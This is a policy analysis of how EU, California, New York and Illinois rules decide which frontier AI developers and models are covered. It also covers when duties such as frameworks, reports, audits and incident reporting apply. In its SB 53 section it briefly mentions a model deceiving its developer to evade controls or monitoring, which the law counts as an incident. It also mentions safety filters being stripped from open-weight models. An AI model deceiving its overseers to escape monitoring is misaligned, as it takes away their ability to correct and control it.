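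Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid. The law would apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, or with $100 million of compute. The developer's duties would then cover the whole company, including its smaller models and its security practices. A legislature could also limit the law to developers above a certain level of annual spending. Disputes over how to count compute would remain, but they say the hybrid could be a "sensible, intermediate step". The three state laws later took a similar form, with revenue as the second test.

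Anthropic published its own proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), on the same day. The proposal would limit the rules to the largest developers of the most capable models, identified by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test results, revenue and research spending. It gave two examples of thresholds for company size, drawn from internal discussions: annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. It did not explain how to combine the five measures. A law that applied only to companies meeting all five thresholds would cover far fewer companies than one that applied to any company meeting at least one.

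The accompanying outline, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, ties several of its main duties to deployment. Before deploying a frontier model, a company would have to adopt a safety framework and confirm that it had implemented it. The company would also have to publish a system card (a summary of tests and safeguards) when it deployed a new model or added a substantial new capability. So a proposal that selects companies partly by size can still impose duties at release. Anthropic was writing rules for itself and its rivals, and it acknowledged that the leading labs already had similar frameworks. It wanted a law partly so that they could not withdraw them.

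### Banks, drugs and gatekeepers

Ball and Ramakrishnan rely heavily on a comparison between banks and drug companies. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. Once a drug has shipped, the manufacturer's later actions don't usually make it more dangerous, so regulators can concentrate on the drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is closer to banking, because hundreds of millions of people may depend on one system and attackers keep finding new ways to get past its safeguards or feed it malicious instructions.

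The comparison works well for models that run on the developer's own servers, where the company can change the model or its safeguards at any time, but less well for models whose weights anyone can download. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer has little more control over those copies than a drug company has over pills it has already sold.

Another difference is that size itself makes a large bank more dangerous, because its failure would bring down others, while research spending is only indirectly linked to harm. High spending suggests that a company may have capable models, and capable models may be dangerous. A compute threshold relies on the same two-step inference. The banking comparison therefore supports continuous supervision of companies better than it supports using a spending threshold to choose which companies to supervise.

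Aviation suggests that regulators need both product rules and company rules. Regulators certify each type of aircraft, and over time the US regulator delegated much of this work to manufacturers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Boeing came to certify 96 percent of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, and 39 percent of the employees who were meant to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Product certification had failed because of problems inside the company. But company-level oversight can fail too. Enron's auditors examined the whole business, and they earned more from consulting for Enron ($27 million) than from auditing it ($25 million).

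The European Commission already designates certain companies as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act of 2022, which regulates competition among very large online platforms. It presumes that a company qualifies if it meets two conditions. The first is annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. The second is running a platform service in at least three member states that has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. A company that meets both conditions must notify the Commission but can argue that it should not be designated, and the Commission can designate a company that falls short of them. The procedure for AI models with systemic risk is much the same.

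Gatekeeper status still depends on a product as well as a company. A company with high revenue doesn't qualify unless it also has a service with the required reach, and the main duties apply to the services that the Commission lists. When the Commission designated Google's parent company, Alphabet, in September 2023, the list included Google Search and YouTube. It left out Gmail, which met the numerical thresholds, because Alphabet persuaded the Commission that Gmail was not an important gateway. The EU's best-known company-level regime is therefore also a hybrid, although its product test is based on reach, while the test in the American AI laws is based on the amount of computation used to develop a model.

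### Split companies and cheap capabilities

A developer might try to escape a $1 billion spending threshold by splitting into two subsidiaries that each spend $750 million on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has long dealt with this kind of trick. Courts can hold owners responsible for a company that they use as a shell, labor law can treat closely integrated businesses as a single employer, and banking regulators look at who controls whom. An attempt would also be conspicuous because so few companies work at the frontier. Their sample wording refers only to "an individual or entity", but a legislature could easily add up the spending of affiliates, as the state laws do with revenue.

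Developers can get around a compute threshold as well. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier abilities while staying below one: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute for inference. These are harder to police than a sham subsidiary because a developer may have an honest reason for each of them. Ball had already argued in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in Hyperdimensional, that developers want to use less compute whatever the law says, because compute costs money.

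The more troubling objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. If a firm with a $50 million budget could, in a few years, build a model that would help an amateur make a biological weapon, a $1 billion threshold would not cover that firm. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* predicted that many more companies would produce frontier models if pre-training stopped being the main source of progress. That would make the problem worse.

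Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based regulation might not be adequate in such a world, but argue that it would still be necessary because the leading companies would still encounter new risks first. For everyone else, they consider a second company-level regime, if the number of firms is manageable. They also consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about making infrastructure harder to attack, probably with the help of frontier models. They admit that they have no very good answer for how to regulate the remaining risks.

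The strength of this objection depends on where the danger lies. If any model above a certain level of ability can help with a weapon, the law should keep covering such models as they become cheap to build. A fixed compute threshold is then useful because it covers more companies over time, although better algorithms would let some dangerous models fall below it. If the main danger is that nobody yet understands the newest systems, the law should cover only the leading companies, and a high spending threshold can do that without constant revision.

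## July 2025: the EU spreads a model's duties over its whole life

The EU worked out the details of its rules for individual models in the same month that Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies. Independent experts finished a voluntary Code of Practice on July 10, 2025, and the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on July 18. The guidelines do not bind companies, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission interprets the Act to mean that most of a provider's duties for a model last as long as the model does.

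### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), places four duties on providers of all general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and provide it on request to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these rules) and national authorities. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. The first two duties don't apply to providers of open-source models unless the model has systemic risk.

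Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The two articles leave much of the timing unspecified. A provider has to keep its documentation up to date, so that duty clearly continues, but Article 55 doesn't specify how often to evaluate a model or whether one thorough evaluation before release would be enough. Its wording suggests not, because the risks may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use, and a single assessment could hardly cover all three. The Act's preamble is more explicit. Under recital 114, providers should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic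 risks" and take measures along the model's entire lifecycle. Recital 115 extends cybersecurity over the lifecycle too, where appropriate. What this means in practice depends on when a model's life begins and which later versions belong to it.

### One pre-training run, one model

The European Commission answers both questions in section 2.2 of the guidelines. A model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities. The smaller experimental runs that often come first don't count. Anything the provider, or someone working on its behalf, later develops from the large run is still the same model, whether before or after the model reaches the market.

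Suppose a company finishes a large pre-training run in the spring and releases a chatbot model based on it in September. The following January, it applies much more reinforcement learning and releases a reasoning model under a different name. In April it sells a compressed version for phones, made by storing the same weights less precisely. On the Commission's reading, all three products are one model, and all the extra training adds to a single running total of compute.

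The duties then fall at the following times:

| Duty | When the provider owes it | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, and information for companies building on the model | For each model placed on the market, with updates throughout its life | Release-time, then continuous |
| Copyright policy | Throughout the life of every relevant model | Continuous |
| Public summary of training content | For each model placed on the market, with updates when the AI Office's template calls for them | Release-time, with some updates |
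| Systemic risk assessment and mitigation | Throughout the model's life, with fuller checks at regular intervals and before key decisions | Continuous |
| Cybersecurity | Throughout the model's life, where appropriate | Continuous |
| Reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay after an incident | Event |

The Commission expects a mix of ongoing measures and more thorough ones, so the provider doesn't have to examine the model equally closely at all times. The Commission doesn't define the "key decisions", but release is obviously one, and giving thousands of employees access to an unreleased model is presumably another.

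The Commission says it reads "model" so broadly because developers work iteratively, and techniques such as distillation, compression and merging the weights of several models make it hard to tell where one model stops and the next starts. A regulator who tried to draw that line would have to rule on many intermediate versions, most of which nobody outside the company ever sees. The broad reading also prevents a company from shedding its duties by retraining a model slightly and renaming it, though the guidelines don't mention this advantage.

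Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) finds that the final guidelines state more explicitly than the draft that the compute test for a "new" model applies only to outsiders who modify an existing one. The original provider could therefore use more compute for post-training than for pre-training and still have the same model.

### What the broad reading costs

The first drawback is that what the law counts as a model no longer matches what companies sell as a product. To find out which rules apply to a product, a customer, journalist or researcher would need to know which pre-training run it came from, and companies often don't disclose this.

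A more serious drawback is that duties tied to release arise only once for each model. "Placing on the market" means *first* making a model available in the EU, so if January's reasoning model is legally the same model as September's chatbot, it is already on the market and its release doesn't trigger those duties again. California's law requires another transparency report for a new or substantially modified version. The EU relies on its continuous duties to cover the same change. That may work better, because those duties also cover changes between releases, but it depends on the provider noticing that a change is important enough to justify a full reassessment.

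The broad reading also affects the transitional rules. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance, and the guidelines apply this deadline to those models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A company that released a model in June 2025, and a much stronger version from the same pre-training run in March 2026, could argue that the later deadline covers both. A competitor that started a new pre-training run for its March 2026 model would have to comply immediately. This is an odd result for a safety law, because the two March 2026 models could be equally capable, but the difference disappears in August 2027.

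The guidelines leave some boundaries unclear. They mention distillation as a reason for the broad reading, but a distilled model is usually a separate network from its parent. Suppose a company distills a large model trained with 10^26 operations into a small one trained with 10^24. If the small model is a continuation of the large one, the full systemic-risk duties apply to it. If it is a new model, the annex to the guidelines lets the provider leave out the compute used to train the parent, which puts the small model well below the 10^25 threshold. For a merged model, the annex adds up the compute behind all the combined weights, but the guidelines don't explain which model's lifecycle the merged model belongs to.

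### When an outsider changes the model

Many companies fine-tune models that someone else developed, for example to answer questions about their own products. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a modified model only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

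A third of the original training compute is far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so when an outsider trains the whole model further, the number of parameters cancels out and only the ratio of new data to old matters. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, the outsider would cross the threshold at about 5 trillion. Reinforcement learning would cross it with fewer, since generating the model's attempts also takes compute. The Commission chose a relative threshold because, for the same amount of data, a fixed one would have been easier to cross with a large model than with a small one.

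Outsiders often don't know how much compute went into the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the outsider's limit is 10^26 if the developer has published the figure, but thirty times lower if the figure is secret and impossible to estimate. A customer who modifies the model can therefore take on duties just because the developer kept the figure secret.

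An outside developer that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification and the data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the developer must notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55.

The original provider doesn't need a rule like this because its continuous duties already cover whatever it does next. An outsider has no provider duties until the law makes it a provider, so the law has to set the point at which that happens. The Commission also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification by someone else will change the risks. This implies that the original provider should try to anticipate the effects of smaller modifications.

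It isn't always obvious who the modifier is. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding which of them is the modifier.

Lawyers at DLA Piper have criticized the one-third figure. In Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), they report seeing institutions quickly change what open-weight models could do by fine-tuning them on modest datasets, with far less than a third of the original compute. This is a good objection to relying on compute alone. The Commission can reply that the figure is only an indicator and that the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. But a small company is likely to stop reading once it sees that it is below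 a third, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* encourages this by presenting the threshold as a way to spare most developers.

The gap matters most for open-weight models. Removing a model's safety filters, for example, takes very little compute, so someone who did this would probably have no duties under Chapter V of the Act. The original provider, who should have foreseen the removal, could not take the copies back.

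### The Code's safety chapter

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns Article 55 into specific steps. Companies that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance. Others have to show that their own methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures, and can expect more requests for information.

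The chapter has a lighter and a heavier form of assessment. The lighter form consists of evaluations, which can be automated, that the company runs during and after training at points it sets in advance. It can set these points by date, training compute, stage of development, number of people with access, or inference compute. The last option partly makes up for the omission of inference compute from the threshold, because the company can retest a covered model when its thinking budget increases.

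The heavier form is a full assessment in four steps. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyzes each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete the assessment at least once before placing the model on the market and describe the results to the AI Office in a Model Report. It can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

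After release, the company monitors how people use the model and takes account of serious incidents. It may then need to broaden its assessment or repeat the whole process. It has to update the Model Report if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, and generally every six months for its most capable models. If the update is due to a deliberate change to the model, the company has to finish the new assessment before making the changed version available.

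The last rule largely fixes the problem with releases. The company in the earlier example would normally have to reassess its model before launching the reasoning version in January, even though that version legally counts as the model that went on sale in September. A large upgrade would trigger this duty even under the old name, because the duty depends on a material change in capability rather than a new name.

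Even incident reporting, the clearest example in Article 55 of a duty triggered by an event, requires continuous work. Samwald and colleagues point out that a company can't reconstruct the relevant information after an incident, because it may have already lost or overwritten some of it. The company therefore has to keep records before anything goes wrong.

### Measures that cover the whole company

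The guidelines allow a provider to write one copyright policy for all its models and to reuse some risk mitigations across them. Performing these duties separately for each model would duplicate work unnecessarily.

The Code goes further by requiring a single Safety and Security Framework, similar to the frontier AI frameworks in the American laws. In writing it, a company has to take account of the models it is developing, selling and using, so the Framework also covers internal use. It sets out:

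- the levels of risk that the company considers acceptable, and the safeguards it would need at each level
- when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached so far
- who inside the company is responsible for managing the risks

The second item concerns models that may not exist yet, so it is hard to describe as a duty attached to a model. The third concerns the organization itself. Under the Code's Commitment 8, a company has to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and providing assurance that the system works. It also has to give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how companies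 should interpret these provisions and focuses on the division of responsibilities, which it finds most in need of clarification.

The company must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market. Since the notice can fall due before training starts, the Framework may be complete before the model has had much training. The company must then review the Framework every 12 months after the model goes on the market, or sooner if a serious incident or a change in how it develops models casts doubt on the Framework.

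These measures are the developer-level part of the EU's design, but a model still triggers them. A company with no model in the systemic-risk class doesn't need a Framework, however much it spends on research. Company size matters only because the Code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized businesses and for somewhat larger ones that the EU calls small mid-caps.

The EU's company-wide duties are also narrower than those Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted. The Framework covers risks from the company's models, and Article 55 requires protection for a model and its physical infrastructure. A secret training technique is neither a model nor physical infrastructure, so it isn't clear that a company would break any of these rules by letting one be stolen.

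### Dates, and the amendments of 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Companies that were already training a model with systemic risk on that day, or planning to, had two weeks to notify the Commission. For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce the rules, and it promised to treat signatories of the Code as acting in good faith even if they didn't implement every commitment immediately.

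The enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards and have a model withdrawn from the market. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate a model before release. Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million, as it does for the largest developers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

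Providers of models from before August 2025 don't have to retrain them or make them unlearn data where this would be impossible or disproportionately difficult, but they must disclose and justify such cases.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated July 8, amended the AI Act just before enforcement began. Delays in preparing technical standards had made the Act harder to comply with than lawmakers expected, and the amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows no change to the compute threshold, the main duties in Articles 53 and 55, or the dates for general-purpose models. The amendment also made the Commission, instead of the AI Office and a board of national representatives, responsible for judging whether a code of practice is adequate.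 The AI Office is part of the Commission, so this probably makes little difference to companies.

The Code was supposed to be temporary. Once the EU has harmonized standards for general-purpose models, a company that follows them will be legally presumed to comply, which isn't true of a company that follows the Code. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on October 21, 2026, reports that the Commission hadn't yet asked the standards bodies to write any such standards.

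The Commission can revise or withdraw its guidelines when experience, technology or a court ruling makes it necessary. In May 2026 its website still offered only the July 2025 version, and the guidelines appear to have remained unchanged through early December. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, campaigners in late November were asking EU leaders to enforce the existing rules fully and to build the EU's ability to check what providers report about themselves, including how much compute they use.

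## September 2025 to July 2026: three states attach duties to the large developer

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, about ten weeks after the European Commission published its guidelines. By July 2026, New York and Illinois had adopted California's compute and revenue tests and added their own duties.

### The test in section 22757.11

The final text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". Only a foundation model can qualify, meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The second test looks at the company's "annual gross revenues", counted together with those of its affiliates. As a formula:

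- Frontier developer: C > 10^26
- Large frontier developer in year t: C > 10^26 and R(t − 1) > $500 million

C is the most compute the company has used on any one foundation model, or intends to use on one it has begun training. R(t − 1) is the company's gross revenue for the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

The second test counts revenue of every kind, so a company that earns $600 million from advertising and nothing from AI passes it. The test also includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies under common control, so a lab with no sales of its own passes if its parent company has enough revenue.

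The developer must have used the compute itself, or intend to. A firm that uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune someone else's model, which was trained with 2 × 10^26, has not itself used 10^26, so on the natural reading it isn't a frontier developer. The EU wrote its one-third rule for firms like this, while California leaves them out.

The compute condition has no end date. A company that has trained a frontier model remains a frontier developer even if it deletes the model and never trains another. Arnold and Bernardo had suggested letting models drop out of the rules once they fell out of use, but in California a company leaves the heavier tier only by earning less. (The Illinois General Assembly wrote "trains" where California has "has trained". This might let a company out once it stops training large models, though a court might not read that much into a change of tense.)

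Three invented companies show how the tests combine.

A startup with no revenue that has raised $4 billion and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and owes the basic duties. It doesn't need a frontier AI framework, however capable its model is. If a company with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year bought control of it, the startup would immediately become a large frontier developer.

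A company might train a frontier model in 2026, when its revenue is $300 million, then pass $500 million in revenue in July 2027 and reach $1.1 billion by December. Its status under California's law doesn't change in July, because its 2026 revenue determines its status throughout 2027. It becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028, with no grace period to write its framework. But it gets about five months' warning, because it knows in July that its 2027 revenue has passed the threshold.

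A company that earns $80 billion a year and has trained ten models with 6 × 10^25 operations each isn't a frontier developer and has no duties under the law. The models took 6 × 10^26 operations in total, but the law counts each one separately. If the company starts a run that it intends to take to 2 × 10^26 operations, it has the full set of duties from the first day of that run, because it already meets the revenue threshold.

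The definition of a frontier *developer* covers intended compute, but a frontier *model* is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. When the rich company's run is half finished, the company is plainly covered, but it is less clear that the unfinished model is. If the weights leaked at that stage and someone used them to hurt people, the company could argue that the incident didn't involve a frontier model. The argument seems weak, since it would leave the words "initiated the training of" with little effect.

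### How California arrived at it

In July 2025 the bill had a single tier, the "large developer", defined only as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. From 2027 the state's attorney general could replace that definition by regulation.

The revenue test came from a July 16 hearing of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for the hearing, the committee explained that the California Report had found compute alone an imperfect way to decide who should be covered. Senator Wiener therefore agreed to add a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, with the stated aim of sparing smaller startups. The figure came from Anthropic's transparency proposal, published nine days earlier. The same amendments would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give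 an AI auditing industry time to develop.

A second analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated September 11, lists further changes that Wiener made in response to opponents. The amended bill raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, dropped the audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It also added the lower tier for developers that meet only the compute test.

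Under the early July draft, the startup in the first example would have owed every duty in the bill. After the July 16 amendments, it would have owed none of the developer's duties, because it had no revenue. Under the final law, it owes some of those duties but not all. The September changes mostly narrowed the bill, but they also brought some companies back under it.

A more important change to the design was that the final law confines almost all of the duties to frontier models. In the July drafts, a large developer's duties concerned its foundation models in general, including those below 10^26 operations. The developer could leave some models out of its safety protocol, but it had to explain how it decided that they posed no material catastrophic risk. This was close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's hybrid, since one very large model made the duties apply to the company's smaller ones too.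 Under the final law, if a company has a capable agent above the threshold and a smaller model below it that contains dangerous biological knowledge, its framework has to cover only the agent.

The whistleblower chapter kept the older, wider scope, since its definition of catastrophic risk refers to any foundation model. The law therefore protects an employee at a frontier developer who reports a serious danger from a smaller model, even though the company does not have to mention that model in its framework.

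The attorney general lost the power to rewrite the definitions, and only the Legislature can now change them. The Department of Technology must recommend updates by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must consider whether companies could tell before training that a definition covers them, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders could check it. The Legislature acknowledges in the Act's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that this may require another law.

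The Assembly committee recorded that three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill and that Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The state chamber of commerce and two technology trade groups said they would oppose it unless lawmakers amended it. Some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

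### What sets off each duty

SB 53 has continuous, release-time and event duties, and only some of them fall on every frontier developer.

| Duty in SB 53 | When the company owes it | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework | Continuous | Large frontier developers |
| Review the framework | Continuous, at least once a year | Large frontier developers |
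| Send the state summaries of risk assessments about internal use | Continuous, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | Continuous, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly ones to directors | Large frontier developers |
| Don't silence or punish safety staff who report dangers, and tell them their rights | Continuous | Every frontier developer |
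| Don't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Continuous | Every frontier developer |
| Publish a basic transparency report | Release-time | Every frontier developer |
| Add summaries of risk assessments and outside testing to that report | Release-time | Large frontier developers |
| Report a critical safety incident | Event: within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer |
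| Publish a materially changed framework, with reasons | Event: within 30 days | Large frontier developers |

The basic report, which a developer can include in a system card, gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The startup's report doesn't have to cover the model's dangers, even if the model is the most capable in the world.

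The startup would also have to report critical safety incidents, but the law defines these narrowly. The July version included any unauthorized access to a foundation model's weights. In the final law, theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring counts even if no one is injured, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. This can happen while the model is still in internal use, and the state's reporting form must include a place to note that.

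The penalty clauses in California, New York and Illinois apply only to *large* frontier developers. In California, a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish a required transparency report breaks the law, but the Act sets no civil penalty for it. The Act does let employees sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation and recover their legal fees.

A large developer's framework determines what many of its other duties require. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, and how the company reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses one extensively in-house. It doesn't specify how strict these provisions must be. But a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives companies some reason to promise less. A company that promises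 outside testing before every release breaks the law if it skips the testing once, while a company that promises only to consider outside testing can skip it.

A company has to publish and explain any material change to its framework, which is meant to discourage it from weakening its commitments, but it has 30 days to do so. On the text of the Act, a company could drop a promise, release a model under the weaker rule the next day, and publish the new framework four weeks later. The ban on misleading statements limits this somewhat, because the company has to describe in its transparency report the steps it took under the framework. A requirement to publish changes before they take effect would have prevented this.

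### New York signs one test and enacts another

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California was still drafting. The text that Governor Kathy Hochul later signed, printed in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), picked out companies by what they had spent on compute. A "large developer" was a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models. Its definition of a frontier model had two branches:

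- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million
- a model distilled from one of those, at a compute cost above $5 million

Any developer that had trained a model of the first kind had already spent $100 million, so the separate spending condition mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled. If each distilled model cost $6 million, such a company would have needed to make 17 of them to qualify as a large developer.

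This test would have covered the startup with no revenue if its training run cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, and the growing company from the day it finished its model, regardless of its sales. The rich company with ten small models would still not have been covered. Spending accumulated over the years, so a company that qualified once would have qualified permanently. The status could also pass to another company with a model, because anyone who acquired full intellectual property rights in a frontier model took over the seller's responsibilities.

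Most of the duties in this version applied before deployment. A large developer had to adopt and publish a safety protocol, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. It could not deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. New York had combined a developer-level trigger with duties tied mainly to release, much as Anthropic had proposed that summer.

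Hochul wanted California's text instead. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she opened negotiations with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, and at first neither side would compromise. They settled on California's language with several changes. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe that one had occurred. Frameworks would have to describe "in detail" how a company *handles* risks, while California's need only describe how it *approaches* them. A new state office would oversee the law. The sponsors gave up the compute-spending test and the ban on releasing unsafe models.

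Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it afterwards, as New York governors often do. For a few months, the signed text and the agreed version had different triggers. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reported that the law covered companies with more than $500 million in revenue. That was the agreed trigger, but the signed text didn't mention revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* warned that the agreed revisions weren't yet part of the enacted text. They became law in March 2026 through a New York State Senate bill that repealed and replaced the whole article, effective January 1, 2027. Articles about the RAISE Act from before that spring may describe either version.

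The replacement also dropped the branch for distilled models, a change that drew less attention than the loss of the spending test. A large developer that makes a small, cheap copy of its best model will probably have no duties for that copy in New York, because the copy's training falls far below 10^26 operations. The December text would have covered the copy if it cost more than $5 million to train.

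### A filing before any development

New York's main addition is section 1428, which has no equivalent in California. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), from January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, in whole or in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs.

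The statement identifies the company, its offices in New York and three people officials can contact. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 percent or more, so many will have no owners to list. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

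This is a registration requirement, not a license. The section gives the office no grounds to refuse a statement because a model seems dangerous, and the company doesn't have to describe its models' abilities. But the duty covers development, so a large developer that trains a model in New York has to file before it has anything to release.

The law splits the cost of running the scheme among the large developers in "pro rata shares" but does not specify the basis for those shares. A company that fails to file can also owe a penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a year, that is $365,000, or less than 0.1% of revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. The penalty clause also refers to a "large frontier model", which the Act does not define. The term presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer. Illinois copied the clause, including the undefined term.

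The office must publish the names of the companies that have filed. This may be the most useful part, because the public will have an official record of which companies accept that the law covers them. A company that wrongly believes it is exempt won't be listed, but its rivals and staff may notice that it is missing.

Section 1425 adds a model-level condition by limiting the entire article to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or runs at least partly in New York. The company's total revenue counts, wherever it was earned, but the duties attach only to models with some connection to the state. This limit hardly matters for released models, because a chatbot available across the country operates in New York too. It could matter for models used internally. If a company trains a model in Texas and only its engineers in California work with it, the New York framework doesn't have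 to cover that model, and the company doesn't have to give New York's office summaries of its risks. The law applies once someone in the company's Manhattan office starts using the model.

The state office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements where it thinks they would help safety and transparency. But the statute doesn't expressly let the office change who counts as a large frontier developer. California's agencies have no comparable general power to write rules.

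### Illinois requires audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The bill had passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk. An earlier Illinois House proposal by Representative Daniel Didech, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, also included outside audits.

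The Daily Herald misreported the trigger when it described the law as covering models "that generate more than $500 million in annual revenue". The revenue threshold applies to the developer, so a frontier model that earns nothing is covered if its developer is large enough.

Every year, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act. That section contains the rules on frontier AI frameworks, transparency reports, summaries about internal use and misleading statements, so the auditor has to check all four. DLA Piper (2026) describes it by its title, as the section on frontier AI frameworks. The audit doesn't cover incident reporting, which is in a separate section.

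The auditor must have relevant expertise and access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking copies. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the rules. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to supervising the company as an organization. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

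Illinois's independence rules bar the company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. But the company still picks and pays its auditor. It is also unclear whether a consulting contract would count as a financial interest, as owning shares would, so the wording might permit the kind of consulting work that Enron's auditors did. The auditor would at least have to disclose its staff's conflicts of interest and how it handles them.

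A company passes its audit by showing that it follows its own framework. The auditor has no statutory standard for how safe a model should be, so a company with a weak framework and good records could do better than one with an ambitious framework that it sometimes fails to follow.

#### Which duties start when

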